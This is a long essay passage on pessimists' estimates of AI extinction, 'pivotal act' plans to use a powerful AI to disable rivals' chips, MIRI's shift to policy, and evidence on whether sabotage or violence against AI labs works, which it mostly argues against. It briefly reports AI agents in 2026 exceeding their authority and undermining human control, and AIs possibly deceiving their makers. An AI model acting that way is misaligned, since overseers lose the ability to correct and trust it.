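Almost half of this still comes from the hopeful model, despite its one chance in a hundred, because bad surprises can subtract at most the 1% in the gloomy model, while a good one can add 79 points. But the hopeful model no longer makes the gamble a bad one. Even if switching on the superintelligence gains nothing under the grim model, it gains 1.6 points overall under the gloomy model and loses only 0.2 under the hopeful one. The hopeful model would need a probability above 8% to make the gamble a bad one.

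So Yudkowsky can't base much of his refusal on the chance that he is wrong. He bases it on the claim that the superintelligence wouldn't really have a 3% chance of behaving well. A pessimist who expects some pleasant surprises has a reason to refuse the gamble even if the 3% estimate is correct.

Yudkowsky's comparison with rockets, which tend to explode when their designers are wrong, also applies to only some kinds of error. It is a good reason to distrust a plan for building safe superintelligence, which needs many things to go right. But a forecast that all such plans will fail is itself a complicated claim about an untested field. If AI improves more gradually than Yudkowsky expects, or proves more useful for alignment research, his forecast is too pessimistic.

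Yudkowsky could reply that one serious unsolved problem is enough to cause extinction, so correcting a mistake about one danger would leave the others. Christiano wrote that, similarly, any one of several approaches to alignment might be enough to prevent it, and that people working on the problem could keep adjusting them. He said his own research concentrated on cases in which almost everything went wrong, but he thought much of humanity's chance of survival came from easier cases.

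### Does doubt weaken the warning too?

A pessimist who takes other people's estimates seriously when he considers a gamble should presumably do the same when he warns the public. If he gave equal weight to his own 99% and the AI researchers' median of 10%, his estimate would be about 55%. Even if he deferred to them completely, he would still warn of a one-in-ten chance of extinction or something nearly as bad. Axios compared this with Boeing's head of safety telling passengers before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe.

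People with estimates in this range do warn the public. IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) reports that Hinton, despite his doubts about all such numbers, said a 10% chance of extinction within a decade was not unreasonable and urged caution. Christiano, whose estimate was 15% over three years, wrote that the AI industry was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level and called for domestic and international coordination.

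Doubt about the estimate of doom weakens the case for warnings less than the case for gambles, because a warning does comparatively little harm if the estimate is too high. It might alarm people needlessly or delay useful technology, but it wouldn't remove humanity's main chance of survival. It may even help, if that chance depends on companies and governments paying attention.

The size of the estimate matters more when the warning is used to demand a policy. One reader of Hanania's article argued that a 2% and a 17% chance of extinction call for similar policies, since either is far too high. That is plausible for safety testing or a temporary slowdown, but less obvious for a worldwide halt lasting decades, which could cause many deaths by delaying medical advances. AI researchers' concern about risk did not always lead them to favor restraint. In the December 2024 survey, about half gave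 at least a 10% chance to the worst outcomes, but in Portfolio's breakdown by preferred pace of development, 34% wanted it faster and 34% slower. Opinion may have shifted since then. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November on a new survey in which more than half of the researchers favored slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI.

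Deferring to low estimates can also be circular. Another reader of Hanania's article suggested that some optimistic forecasters expect governments to ban or seriously restrict the technology. If a forecaster puts the chance of extinction at 5% for that reason, the estimate is not evidence that restrictions are unnecessary. Pessimists who stopped warning because of it would make those restrictions less likely.

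Deferring causes another problem if everyone does it. Suppose a hundred researchers study the danger separately, then each reports the group's average instead of his own conclusion. They will appear to agree strongly although nobody has found new evidence, and a researcher who notices a real danger will hardly move the average. Yudkowsky mocked this habit in the 2022 post, telling readers who felt obliged to give his view some small weight that he would rather they didn't, and that they should at least stay out of the way of people acting on it.

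A pessimist can avoid the problem by giving two estimates of doom, the one his own model implies and the one he believes after allowing for other people's disagreement. He should rely on the second when considering any act that could do irreversible harm. The first is still worth publishing with his reasons, so that others can examine them and correct him before anyone acts on them.

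## Why do some pessimists oppose using a powerful AI to shut down everyone else's?

Critch thought the plan to use a safe superhuman AI against rivals would do damage years before anyone could carry it out. He published his objections in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022), less than three weeks after Yudkowsky's "death with dignity" post. By April 2022 he had heard dozens of people argue that a company that built such an AI would have a duty to use it this way. This gamble is more tempting than switching on an untested system because the people who would take it believe their own AI is safe.

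### The argument for disabling the rivals

Critch reconstructs the argument for a shutdown as follows. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI that can match people at most kinds of thinking, could cause human extinction unless its makers align it with great care. If the first group to build a safe AGI lets other projects continue, one of them will eventually build an unsafe one that kills everyone. So once the first group believes it can safely give its AI instructions, it should use the AI to destroy every other project's hardware, perhaps with tiny machines that attack chips or drones that burn out electronics.

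Critch accepts both premises, except that he would say "the world", not "the group", allows the other projects to continue. The original wording implies that the first group is responsible for stopping everybody else, so the conclusion seems to follow at once.

Critch heard some people say, for effect, that a company should melt all the chip factories as soon as it had AGI, then deny meaning it when he asked. But at least a dozen stood by the idea and told him that force was the only moral course, since otherwise nobody would stop the other companies. Critch's broad definition of force included hacking into competitors' computers, wrecking their machines without hurting anyone, flooding the media with AI-written campaigns to get them closed down, and threatening to do such things. He was relieved that none of the successful AI companies seemed to agree. He also wanted the jokes to stop, because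 people who took them seriously might be badly frightened.

One commenter questioned whether the other projects had to be shut down. A company with a safe AGI might protect people by developing vaccines against new viruses, threatening to shut down any AI that attacked, and helping its rivals reach agreements. It could also use its lead to grow faster than its rivals. He later conceded that caution takes time, so a less careful project might overtake the safe one.

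### A company does not have to act alone

Critch replies that a company can get help. Before it has AGI, it will probably develop other abilities that surprise people, and it can demonstrate them to influential outsiders who had thought them impossible or harmless. Those outsiders can then help bring in regulation. Critch thinks people reach the violent conclusion only because they assume the company must act alone, at the last minute and by force.

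He also argues that merely intending to disable the rivals does harm. The company would have to hire people who could tolerate a hostile attitude toward the rest of the world, and who would find it hard to cooperate with other institutions in good faith. Trust inside the company would also suffer as it grew, because employees would know one another less well and might suspect that a new colleague who questioned the plan was about to betray it. If the company got a powerful system, its staff would feel pressure to use it quickly, before competitors could shut them down or prepare a defense.

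Rivals would hear about the plan, if only because people change jobs. They would expect the winner to take everything, and they might fear for their physical safety, since a raid on their hardware could go wrong and kill someone. Frightened companies would hurry and take more risks. In a later post, Critch added that the chief executive of the company planning the shutdown would also have reason to worry, because an engineer willing to attack other companies for the greater good might one day copy the AI onto a thumb drive and use it against his employer.

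Planning to shut down rivals can do more harm than good, even if succeeding would make humanity safer. Suppose a hypothetical company has a 20% chance of building AGI first and a 30% chance that its system would then be safe, so it could safely disable its rivals in 6% of cases. If doing so would raise humanity's chance of survival from 10% to 60%, the plan adds three percentage points overall. But rivals respond to the plan by rushing their own work, whether or not the company ever carries it out. If their haste lowers the chance of survival by four points in the other 94% of cases, the plan loses almost 3.8 points, more than it gains. If their haste lowers that chance by only two points, the plan is still worthwhile.

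A deep pessimist might put the chance of survival without the act at 1%. Rivals' haste could then lower that chance by at most one percentage point, which makes the plan look better. But someone that pessimistic usually thinks the company will fail at alignment too. If the system has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being safe, the plan adds only about a hundredth of a point, and slightly more haste from rivals would cancel that gain. The plan therefore appeals most to people who are pessimistic about everyone else's AI but hopeful about their own.

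Several commenters thought Critch exaggerated the effect on rivals. One pointed out that companies already had ample reasons to race. Another argued that the founders' attitude hardly mattered, because a truly aligned AGI would persuade them to attack if that was a good idea and dissuade them if it wasn't. This is a fair reply about the final decision, but it assumes that the AGI is aligned, and years of suspicion and haste could make that less likely. Critch told a critic that people who analyzed only the act forgot that someone has to build an organization capable of it first.

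### Ordering an AI to attack

A company may wrongly believe its AI is safe, because the AI could be deceiving its makers or have goals they don't understand. Critch thought invading other people's property was dangerous enough without this uncertainty.

Events in 2026 have made the worry more concrete. That autumn, MIRI wrote of "a series of rogue AI incidents", and Christiano thought recent incidents had shown that training could lead AI agents to undermine human control. A developer whose agents exceed their authority has little reason to trust an unverified system to attack every rival's hardware and then stop.

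Critch thinks humanity should develop ways to destroy AI hardware in an emergency, for instance if an AGI escaped onto the internet or an irresponsible country was building one unsafely. He prefers non-nuclear electromagnetic pulse devices, which disable electronics with a burst of energy, to explosives. People often confuse this position with the idea that the companies developing AGI should be the ones to plan and build these weapons, but he rejects that idea.

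A town might similarly want someone to be able to cut off a dangerous factory's electricity without giving the switch to a competing factory. The competitor would profit from using it, and the other factories would arm themselves or rush to get their own. Giving the power to a public body would still leave dangers, since governments also compete and a strike on another country's computers could start a war. But a public body can at least publish the conditions for using force, and its rivals are not all trying to build the same product first.

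### "There are no pivotal weak acts"

Yudkowsky made the case for drastic action in *AGI Ruin*, and Critch's *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022) quotes the central passage. In it, Yudkowsky argues that there is no "pivotal weak act", meaning something an AI too weak to be dangerous could do to stop everyone else from building a dangerous one. Preventing every other project from creating AGI takes a great deal of power, and an AI with that much power would not be too weak to be dangerous. If a gentle measure were enough, people could take it now without the AI.

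Yudkowsky's example of an inadequate measure was a language model that posted well-informed scientific arguments on Twitter. It might improve public debate, but Facebook's AI lab would still destroy the world six months later. Burning all the specialized chips would stop the lab. According to *Summary of “AGI Ruin”*, a pivotal act could leave the world with very little remaining risk, but an AI capable of one would be hard to align. In the version of his essay that MIRI published, Yudkowsky allowed that science might solve alignment with a hundred years and unlimited retries, but he didn't expect anyone to solve it in time on the first attempt that mattered.

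Critch agreed with Yudkowsky that there are no weak pivotal acts, and saw this as a reason for nobody to attempt a pivotal act alone. Yudkowsky took it as a reason to think that survival required a frightening act that nobody knew how to perform safely, so he was not urging companies to attack one another with the systems they had. The two disagreed mainly about whether anything less drastic could work.

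Many commenters shared his doubts about governments. One compared AGI with gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses or bacteria more dangerous to study them. Regulators had plenty of proposals and frightening demonstrations, he wrote, and the world still had not banned it. He expected a ban on AGI to be harder, because everyone knows what a plague is and there is far less money in making one. Yudkowsky told Critch to get gain-of-function research banned first, and promised to change how he talked about pivotal acts if Critch then achieved the larger goal. Critch replied that, looking from outside the universe, he might bet on Yudkowsky's side, but he didn't think giving up on mainstream institutions was productive.

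The commenter who had raised gain-of-function research complained that Critch listed the problems with acting alone but never compared them with the difficulty of getting every major government to act together. He thought a lone project was several orders of magnitude more likely to succeed, even after allowing for its rivals' reactions. On the Effective Altruism Forum, another reader argued that people who reasoned this way had not committed a fallacy and were just much more pessimistic than Critch about persuading global institutions. The reader added that "Humanity should do X" was not a plan, but agreed with Critch that advocating such attacks was harmful, especially when the advocates had little influence over the companies they wanted to act.

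A company that used its AI to burn the world's chips would then have to stop others from replacing them. Every government would treat the company as an enemy, and the factories would start making new chips, so it would need an AI that could defeat armies and prevent the rebuilding for years. One skeptic concluded that the company would have to become a world government, and doubted that an AI capable of this would be much easier to align than one trusted with everything. That would undercut the case for a pivotal act, whose attraction was supposed to be that a limited AI could perform it. Defenders suggested an AI that won governments over with propaganda, or long-lasting microscopic machines that destroyed chips and did nothing else. The skeptic expected people to design new chips that the machines didn't recognize.

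Another commenter proposed a compromise in which nobody should found a company in order to commit a pivotal act, but decent people who happened to have a suitable AI should use it for one. The commenter argued that a norm against this would restrain only the scrupulous, since anyone who wanted to seize power would ignore it. The compromise avoids the years of plotting that Critch feared. But if everyone knew that decent people would carry out a pivotal act when they could, rivals would still have reason to be afraid, and nearly every company believes that its own people are decent.

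### Many institutions instead of one

In his second post, in June 2022, Critch responded to the criticism that he had no alternative. He agreed that humanity might need a large change of course, which he called a pivotal outcome, but he thought many people and institutions could each bring about part of it through what he called a pivotal process.

Critch's example was an "AI immune system", in which the internet becomes much more secure and a network of electromagnetic pulse devices shuts down any equipment that appears to be running a rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed it on the world, but a process if several states and companies designed the devices, agreed to install them on their own territory and ran them separately. The process would be safer because it wouldn't change the whole world at once, and easier because nobody would need to staff a laboratory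 with people who thought like villains. Critch did not predict that humanity would manage it.

Yudkowsky responded by asking who would run the devices, how they would monitor every computer on Earth, and what would happen to countries that refused. He suspected the answer was a world dictatorship, perhaps with drones to kill leaders who resisted. He had chosen "burn all GPUs" (the chips) as his own example to be frank about how frightening such measures are, because, he wrote, "it's easy for things to sound less scary when they're vague."

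Other readers worked out some of the details and found problems. A system that could recognize a rogue AI would have to be complicated, and its operators would have to keep updating it, which would give an AI ways to corrupt it. A pulse device might amount to a missile with a small warhead, so a false alarm could mean firing one into China or Russia. Critch had said that his example needed much more work and asked readers to assume it would succeed. This assumption was reasonable for explaining a distinction, but it left Yudkowsky's challenge unanswered, since the practical dispute is about whether any process would be enough.

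Bensinger gave the longest defense of pivotal acts. He welcomed the idea of processes and said people should choose one if it was the most likely to succeed, but he didn't want Critch to make pivotal acts unmentionable. He argued that if there was even a 10% chance that humanity would need one, it would be better for thoughtful people to have discussed it for years than for a frightened team to improvise it at the last minute.

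He also distinguished between being less likely to cause harm oneself and making harm less likely overall. When American regulators blocked COVID-19 tests early in the pandemic, they reduced the risk of harm from faulty tests, but the lack of testing did much more harm. Likewise, a careful AGI project that had to consult many institutions might be less likely to cause a disaster itself, yet be so slow that a careless project caused one first. Bensinger expected the careful projects to be behind already. He added that no one should destroy the world with their own hands just because something had to be done.

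One of Bensinger's opponents thought they disagreed mainly because some people expect the world to change gradually, through many small acts, while others expect sudden change. Secondarily, he thought, people who see doom as almost certain may accept wilder gambles than people who are slightly more hopeful. Bensinger rejected both explanations. He said he had no general belief in sudden change, and he saw a pivotal act as a specific action that might be the only one to solve a specific problem, not as a desperate gamble. The opponent gave pivotal acts a 2% to 5% chance of being the solution, and Bensinger gave processes about the same chance of being how humanity is saved, if it is saved.

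### Why MIRI turned to governments

MIRI's plan once resembled the one Critch attacked. In 2017 it hoped that a careful project would build a limited, aligned AI, just capable enough to develop technology that would end the period of greatest danger. By 2020 its leaders had concluded that the research they began in 2017 had largely failed. MIRI now describes what followed as "chasing what scraps of hope remained".

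MIRI changed course in 2023. Its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, explained the following January that its leaders had less hope than before that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and that the public and politicians had taken the danger more seriously than they expected. Yudkowsky's article calling for a worldwide moratorium was the most visited page on Time magazine's website for a week. Chuck Schumer, the US Senate majority leader, opened a Senate forum by asking the guests for their doom estimates. In his written statement to the forum, Bourgon said that humanity was nowhere near solving alignment and might need several generations to do it.

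These reasons are about the odds of success. Bourgon thought policy work was very unlikely to save humanity, but that every other plan he knew of was even less likely to. He wrote that MIRI had until recently put more hope in a technical answer because an international agreement was so obviously difficult. He didn't say that MIRI had come to share Critch's fears about hostile teams and frightened rivals. A pessimist who follows Bourgon's reasoning gives up on the pivotal act because nobody can build a safe AI to perform it, and could return to it if somebody did. Even then, Critch would object to an AI company carrying it out.

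One MIRI researcher disagreed with the new priorities. This researcher thought MIRI was still best at research, and expected that convincing scientists and the companies' decision-makers would achieve more in the next few years than regulation would.

MIRI's later communications strategy (2024) aimed to persuade the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. In the meantime, MIRI asked governments and companies to install an "off-switch", the legal and technical means to stop all of that development quickly if they decided to. Its staff chose to speak bluntly rather than bargain in the usual political way, because they thought politicians would pass strong enough laws only if they understood that a misaligned superintelligence would kill their own children.

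MIRI therefore came to ask outsiders for help, as Critch had recommended, but it doubted the kind of evidence he relied on. It supported other groups' demonstrations of early warning signs, though it thought the abilities that worried it most couldn't be demonstrated until it was too late. If that is right, a company that waits for convincing proof before calling in regulators may wait too long. But according to MIRI's own history, the success of ChatGPT started a much wider discussion of extinction. People responded to a surprising ability long before it was deadly, roughly as Critch had predicted.

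Relying on argument also leaves some people unconvinced. One commenter on the strategy, who put the chance of doom below 20%, said that MIRI's case rested on analogies and had produced no new testable predictions. He thought it premature to shut down a whole field on that basis. Governments may well agree until they see more tangible evidence.

MIRI has since worked out what it wants in more detail. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues on its governance team, contains a draft accord that would halt dangerous advances while leaving today's safe applications available. In May 2026, MIRI (2026) described widespread calls for such an agreement. By the autumn, it could cite calls for a possible slowdown from AI chief executives and more than a thousand employees. It had also compiled statements by Chinese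 officials that it interpreted as signs of willingness to cooperate.

The commenter who had cited gain-of-function research admitted a year after Critch's post that he deserved to lose some credit as a forecaster, because governments had moved slightly closer to stopping AI development. They have moved further since. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* reported in September 2026 that the United States and China had begun a dialogue on AI, and in October that six AI companies had signed a White House accord. President Trump described the accord as a way for the companies to "self-police", the Associated Press reported. These steps look a little like the piecemeal process Critch imagined, with several states and companies each doing a part, but none of them would yet stop anyone from building a superintelligence.

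## Would sabotage or violence stop the development of AI?

Treaties take years to negotiate, and someone who expects extinction sooner may think sabotage would be quicker. Yudkowsky thinks it wouldn't work at all. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, written after the attack on Altman's home, he argues this mainly from how the AI industry operates. One reader was uneasy that he hadn't simply called terrorism wrong. Yudkowsky had already told people on Twitter that he wasn't saying terrorism would be worth it if it worked, and had sent them to his 2008 essay on ends and means. Others in AI safety called terrorism evil, but thought that saying so was unlikely to persuade someone already contemplating it.

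### Replaceable people and companies

Yudkowsky thinks nobody in the industry is indispensable. If the head of Google DeepMind decided that superintelligence was too dangerous and tried to close the company, its owners would fire him and appoint someone else. If Google gave up AI research, its researchers would go to other companies. Scientists are all looking for pieces of the same puzzle, so if one never found hers, another would find a different piece a few months later.

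The same would happen with computer chips. AI companies want more of them than Nvidia, the main supplier, can provide. If one company collapsed, its rivals would buy the chips it had wanted, and Nvidia would still sell everything it made.

Yudkowsky contrasts stopping AI development with other causes. A campaigner who prevents one coal-fired power station keeps some carbon dioxide out of the air and makes the world slightly cooler than it would have been. But a superintelligence built anywhere would kill people everywhere, so shutting down 5% of AI research would slightly delay everyone's death rather than save 5% of the victims. The delay would be less than 5%, because research doesn't speed up in proportion to the number of researchers.

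Sabotage or violence might delay AI only briefly. Suppose, using invented numbers, that superintelligence is five years away and that research speed is proportional to the square root of the number of researchers. Permanently losing 5% of them would delay superintelligence by about 47 days, or about nine days if competitors took over four-fifths of the lost work.

Yudkowsky asks how certain a parent must be that a child has terminal cancer before starting to kill puppies. He answers that certainty is irrelevant because killing puppies doesn't cure cancer. One commenter thought people drawn to violence wouldn't recognize themselves in this, since their targets do contribute to the danger. The commenter suggested comparing them instead to someone who kills smokers to stop his daughter's cancer from coming back. This comparison is fairer, and the killing is still useless, but the argument now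 depends on a factual claim about how little any one person contributes to the danger.

He also points to people who want AI to advance faster and who taunt pessimists by asking why they aren't violent. He argues that these people would be afraid to provoke violence if they expected it to slow AI more than it helped their side. This is weak evidence, because people often taunt each other without thinking about the consequences. Another commenter pointed out that one of the posts he quoted was a joke making the same point as his own.

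### What a delay could buy

Violence might slow AI down even if it couldn't stop it for good. Yudkowsky's example of the missing puzzle piece allows for a delay of a few months. One reader, defending local campaigns against AI, thought Yudkowsky had dismissed delay too easily. The reader argued that if Google were winning the race and its lab closed, the world might gain months to pass global laws or make progress on alignment. Someone replied that some local efforts help build a coalition for global ones, but others, including political violence, get in the way.

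Participants in a separate LessWrong discussion asked why violence against AI labs is taboo. One thought that violence is taboo in general. Another objected that few people are complete pacifists and that every law depends on a threat of force. Someone replied that the taboo applies to force outside the law, since people generally accept that only the state may use force. This explains the taboo but, as that person acknowledged, doesn't settle whether a particular act is just.

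One participant then argued that if an international agreement could work but would take time, sabotage only had to slow the labs down. Someone replied that even a very successful disruption might gain a week, while the opposition it provoked would set diplomacy back by years. Another participant thought the main loss would be legitimacy, because a person who acts alone and outside the law ends up in conflict with nearly everyone, as do his associates. People with legitimacy don't need to act alone, because they can persuade a government to close labs that break its rules.

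Nobody offered evidence for the week or the years, but a simple model shows how much depends on them. Suppose superintelligence is 60 months away and governments have a 1% chance each month of agreeing on an effective ban, if they haven't already.

| Delay to AI | Time the talks lose | Chance of a ban in time |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 45.3% |
| One week | None | 45.4% |
| One week | One year | 38.4% |
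| Six months | None | 48.5% |
| Six months | One year | 41.9% |

In this model, a delay helps only if it is longer than the expected setback to the talks. A one-week delay is worth about an eighth of a percentage point, and a 2% chance of setting the talks back by a year would cancel it out. A six-month delay would help unless the chance of a one-year setback were nearly 50%. But the more easily rivals replace what one company loses, the less likely a six-month delay becomes.

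The model leaves out the possibility that violence might frighten people away from AI work, so that replacements stopped coming forward. One commenter guessed that the man accused of attacking Altman's home had reasoned like this. To slow the whole field, though, the fear would have to reach every company in every country. The first people to leave would probably be those who already had doubts about the work, and the companies could protect and pay the rest. Governments would also step in. A reader of Yudkowsky's essay noted that governments treat AI as a core military priority, and that defeating the armed forces of the United States and China would be much harder than winning a legislative battle.

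Violence might also speed up the talks by drawing attention to the danger. Another reader, who didn't condone violence, mentioned the killing of UnitedHealthcare's chief executive in 2024. Many people sympathized with the killer, and the crime set off a wide debate about health insurance. But the company appointed a new chief executive within two months and kept operating, as Yudkowsky would have predicted. Any effect had to come through politics, and researchers have some evidence about what political violence achieves.

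### Armed and unarmed campaigns

Yudkowsky writes that, according to statistics, movements with nonviolent doctrines are more likely to reach their goals, especially in states with working police. He thinks violent factions lose the sympathy of the public and politicians. Two commenters asked which statistics he meant.

The best-known figures on the success of violent and nonviolent campaigns come from the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan. Their 2011 book *Why Civil Resistance Works* covers campaigns between 1900 and 2006, 323 of them according to the R Street Institute's *When Protest Works and When It Backfires*. About 53% of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26% of the violent ones.

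Chenoweth attributes the difference mainly to the number of participants. In an interview for Harvard's Belfer Center, Chenoweth said that people who would never join an armed rebellion may join a campaign that doesn't require them to fight, and that a crowd makes others less afraid to join. A large campaign can then persuade the people a government depends on to stop cooperating with it. Chenoweth told the Harvard Gazette that campaigns that take up arms in response to repression are doing what the regime wants and will probably be "totally crushed."

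Nonviolent and violent revolutions have both succeeded less often in recent years, though nonviolent ones still do better. Chenoweth reported in the Journal of Democracy in 2020 that about a third of nonviolent revolutions since 2010 had succeeded, compared with fewer than a tenth of violent ones.

Part of the gap may come from the circumstances in which people choose violence. A group that faces a brutal government, or has little popular support, may take up arms because peaceful protest looks hopeless. Its campaign would be more likely to fail whichever method it chose.

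Some successful violence may also be missing from the record. One of Yudkowsky's readers argued that winners hide or justify the violence they used, and that people in power have an interest in telling malcontents that violence never works. Suppose that 100 violent and 100 peaceful campaigns each succeed 40% of the time, but historians remember 15 of the 40 violent successes as peaceful. The recorded success rates would then be 29% for violent campaigns and 48% for peaceful ones. This would reproduce most of the gap even though the two methods worked equally well.

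Forgetting on that scale is unlikely for the campaigns that Chenoweth and Stephan counted as violent, many of which were civil wars or insurgencies. It is more plausible for smaller acts within mostly peaceful movements, since the researchers classified each campaign by its main method. In the Scientific American article, a historian cites the British suffragettes, some of whom smashed windows in a campaign that people now remember mostly for its justice. The reader who had raised the problem of hidden violence also mentioned the Weathermen, an American militant group of the 1970s, because some former members later held sought-after university posts. Another commenter replied that their careers don't show that the violence advanced the group's aims.

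The comparison with AI is loose. *You can't trust violence* notes that Chenoweth studied movements that wanted independence or a change of government, whereas campaigners against superintelligence want a particular policy. Its author guesses that nonviolence will matter even more for them.

### Riots and voters

Research on protests in democracies is closer to the case of AI, because it measures public opinion and votes. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay, who had reviewed this literature, was 90% confident that peaceful protests work and 80% confident that violent ones don't, and gave a 40% chance that violent protests backfire. Michael Dickens's *Do Protests Work?* (2025) also gives 90% confidence that peaceful protests work. Dickens had donated to a group that organizes protests against AI, and disclosed that he would prefer to find that protests work.

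He concentrated on studies that use the weather as a natural experiment. Rain keeps some protesters at home, so the size of a protest depends partly on chance. Researchers can compare later votes in places that were unexpectedly wet or dry on the day. Omar Wasow, then at Princeton, did this for the riots that followed Martin Luther King's assassination in April 1968. He estimated that the riots reduced white voters' support for the Democrats, by then the party more closely associated with civil rights, by 5.56 percentage points. The standard error was 2.48 points, so the true loss could plausibly be anywhere from under one point to more than ten.

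For three peaceful American protests, Dickens calculated an average gain of 1.59 points in votes or a similar measure of support. He found that if violent and peaceful protests had the same effect, chance would produce a difference as large as the one between them less than once in 200 times. But his evidence on violent protests comes from Wasow's study alone. If an equally precise study had found no effect and gone unpublished, including it would reduce the average loss from violence to 2.8 points, with a standard error of about 1.8, and chance could easily explain a loss of that size. Several of Yudkowsky's readers suspected this kind of publication bias, and one thought that nobody wants to write or approve a paper showing that violent protest works.

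Laboratory studies have a similar weakness. Dickens describes a 2021 meta-analysis by Orazani and colleagues of 16 studies, 14 of them experiments, on how people react to violent and nonviolent movements. The effect was 0.39 standard deviations in the published studies but only 0.22 in the unpublished ones. That difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for the type of protest, and Dickens found no sign of bias in two other statistical tests. The larger uncertainty is whether someone's reaction to a news article in an experiment predicts what they will do a year later.

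The evidence for the weather method is uneven too. A study of the 2020 Black Lives Matter protests linked rain to votes, but rain in most of the periods the researchers used as a check also seemed to affect votes, including in one a month before the protests began. Dickens left that study out of his average.

Other research has found that riots can move policy in the direction rioters want. *Can Violent Protest Change Local Policy Support?* (Enos, Kaufman and Sands, 2019) compared voting in Los Angeles before and after the 1992 riot and found that support for liberal policies rose, probably because the riot brought more Black and white residents to the polls. This is compatible with Wasow's result, since people who live near a riot may share the grievance behind it, while white voters across the country may see only disorder.

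Researchers in another American project described protests to ordinary citizens, members of civic organizations and public officials. Violence made these people disapprove of the protesters but made a policy response more likely. In Penn Today's *Why violent protests work*, political scientist Daniel Gillion says it would be disingenuous to deny that violent protest can lead to policy change, though he was not encouraging anyone to break the law. Onursal, Hobbs and Wright (2023) argue in *Violence, What is It Good for?* that waves of riots can succeed by wearing down a government's resources and its will to resist.

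Wasow accepts that militant protest in the 1960s had some results. Princeton University's *How Violent Protests Change Politics* (2020) quotes his view that nonviolent protest achieved many of the same results without splitting the Democratic coalition. A writer in Current Affairs (2020) objected to the whole comparison, arguing that researchers' choice of questions about protest influences what people conclude.

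The commenter's figures are a fair summary of this mixed record. If violent protest has a 20% chance of helping and a 40% chance of backfiring, the benefit would have to be more than twice as large as the harm to justify the risk. This is true even though a person with a high doom estimate may think a 20% chance is far better than most desperate gambles offer.

### Radical flanks

A small violent group could in theory help a larger peaceful one in the same movement by making it look reasonable. Social scientists call such a group a radical flank. One of Yudkowsky's readers thought a movement could keep most public sympathy if it had a large official wing that condemned the violence.

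In 2022 the sociologists Brent Simpson and Robb Willer and the social psychologist Matthew Feinberg published two online experiments in which 2,772 participants read about animal rights or climate groups. Support for a moderate group rose when another group in the same movement used radical tactics, because the moderates looked less extreme by comparison. The effect came from the radicals' tactics, not their demands.

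This is evidence for the theory, but the participants read descriptions that clearly separated the two groups. Opponents of an actual movement have good reason to blur the difference. Animal Charity Evaluators' *Better for Animals* calls the research on radical flanks mixed. PeaceWorker's *People Are in the Streets Protesting Donald Trump* says that violent flanks don't generally help peaceful campaigns, and that campaigns that succeed with one tend to do so in spite of it. It cites Wasow's work and a study of French protests by Emiliano Huet-Vaughn.

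Much of the encouraging evidence also comes from disruption that injured nobody. The newsletter Queer Science Lab describes a British survey taken around a motorway protest by the climate group Just Stop Oil. People who knew about the protest were more likely to have warmed to Friends of the Earth, a moderate group, but their beliefs about climate change stayed the same. The Climate Emergency Fund's *CEF Literature Review April 2026* (2026) reports that disruptive climate protests made more people concerned about the climate and did not reduce concern in any section of the population. The fund pays for climate activism, so it has an interest in that result.

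Researchers compared peaceful conventional protest, disruptive but nonviolent protest, and violence in experiments with 3,650 participants. Disruptive nonviolent protest was the most effective at winning concessions from people who resisted change. Pessimists who want to pressure AI companies therefore have an alternative to violence that looks both more effective and less harmful. One commenter who had reviewed the literature guessed that a purely peaceful movement would do best, but knew of no good direct evidence on movements that mix peaceful and violent tactics.

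### How far the evidence reaches

Most of these studies concern crowds with a widely shared grievance. One person who attacks an AI company has no crowd behind him, and officials can treat him as a criminal without conceding anything. The commenter is probably right that such an attack is still more like a violent protest than an uprising. But one attack can't exhaust a government in the way Onursal and colleagues describe, and it is unlikely to bring thousands of new voters to the polls.

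The successes also involved demands that the authorities could grant. Voters in Los Angeles could support more liberal policies for their own city, and a government facing riots can change its own laws. If violence led one country to halt its AI research, companies elsewhere could continue, and some of the researchers would move. A worldwide halt would require rival governments to agree, and none of the studies measured whether violence makes that easier.

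The evidence for peaceful protest has the same limits. Dickens warns that the protests he studied were all large, nationwide and American, and that their aims were not far outside mainstream opinion. He adds that more radical demands might backfire. A demand to stop superintelligence everywhere may be that radical, although Yudkowsky cites surveys in which most people think building it is a terrible idea.

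## What do reckless acts cost the rest of AI safety work?

An attack on an AI company can do harm even if it doesn't slow the industry at all, because it changes how people treat campaigners who had nothing to do with it. Yudkowsky made a milder version of this point in his 2022 post, four years before the attack on Altman's home. He told readers not to wail in the streets, partly because he thought visible panic would lead onlookers to associate a true belief with people who can't control themselves, and if wailing has that effect, arson has a much stronger one.

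### Judging a belief by the people who hold it

Most people have no way to check whether a superintelligence would kill everyone, so they judge the claim by who believes it. This makes some sense, because a belief that appeals mainly to people with poor judgment is less likely to be true. But the believers who make the news are not typical. Suppose 100,000 people worry about extinction from AI and one of them turns violent. A newspaper reader who comes across ten of them in a year, including the violent one, may conclude that a tenth of them are dangerous.

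Officials and company staff can avoid safety researchers even when they know the researchers are harmless. A senator's aide may cancel a meeting with one because it would look bad in the week after an attack.

*Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy*, an essay posted on LessWrong, lists many ways reckless acts could harm other AI safety work. AI companies might shut out anyone sympathetic to safety concerns, ending the informal conversations that sometimes change minds. They might also cite security to justify classifying their research and cancelling outside audits. Colleagues might treat employees who raised doubts as possible accomplices, and cautious young researchers might avoid a stigmatized field, leaving it to people more comfortable with risk.

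Outside the companies, politicians might cancel briefings, while payment processors, web hosts and venues might refuse to deal with safety groups. According to the essay, China's government, which doesn't tolerate violence by private groups, would probably stop engaging with any movement associated with such violence. Opponents could also stage an attack and blame it on safety advocates, who would have trouble proving their innocence.

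The author calls most of these effects likely but gives no past cases or numbers. They are reasonable guesses, but he had already decided what to conclude when he wrote them. One commenter warned that people who support terrorism wouldn't come forward to correct the essay, so its mistakes would remain. The author replied that he had asked two AI systems to look for errors. One suggested including the strongest argument for violence, but he left it out for fear that someone would quote it out of context.

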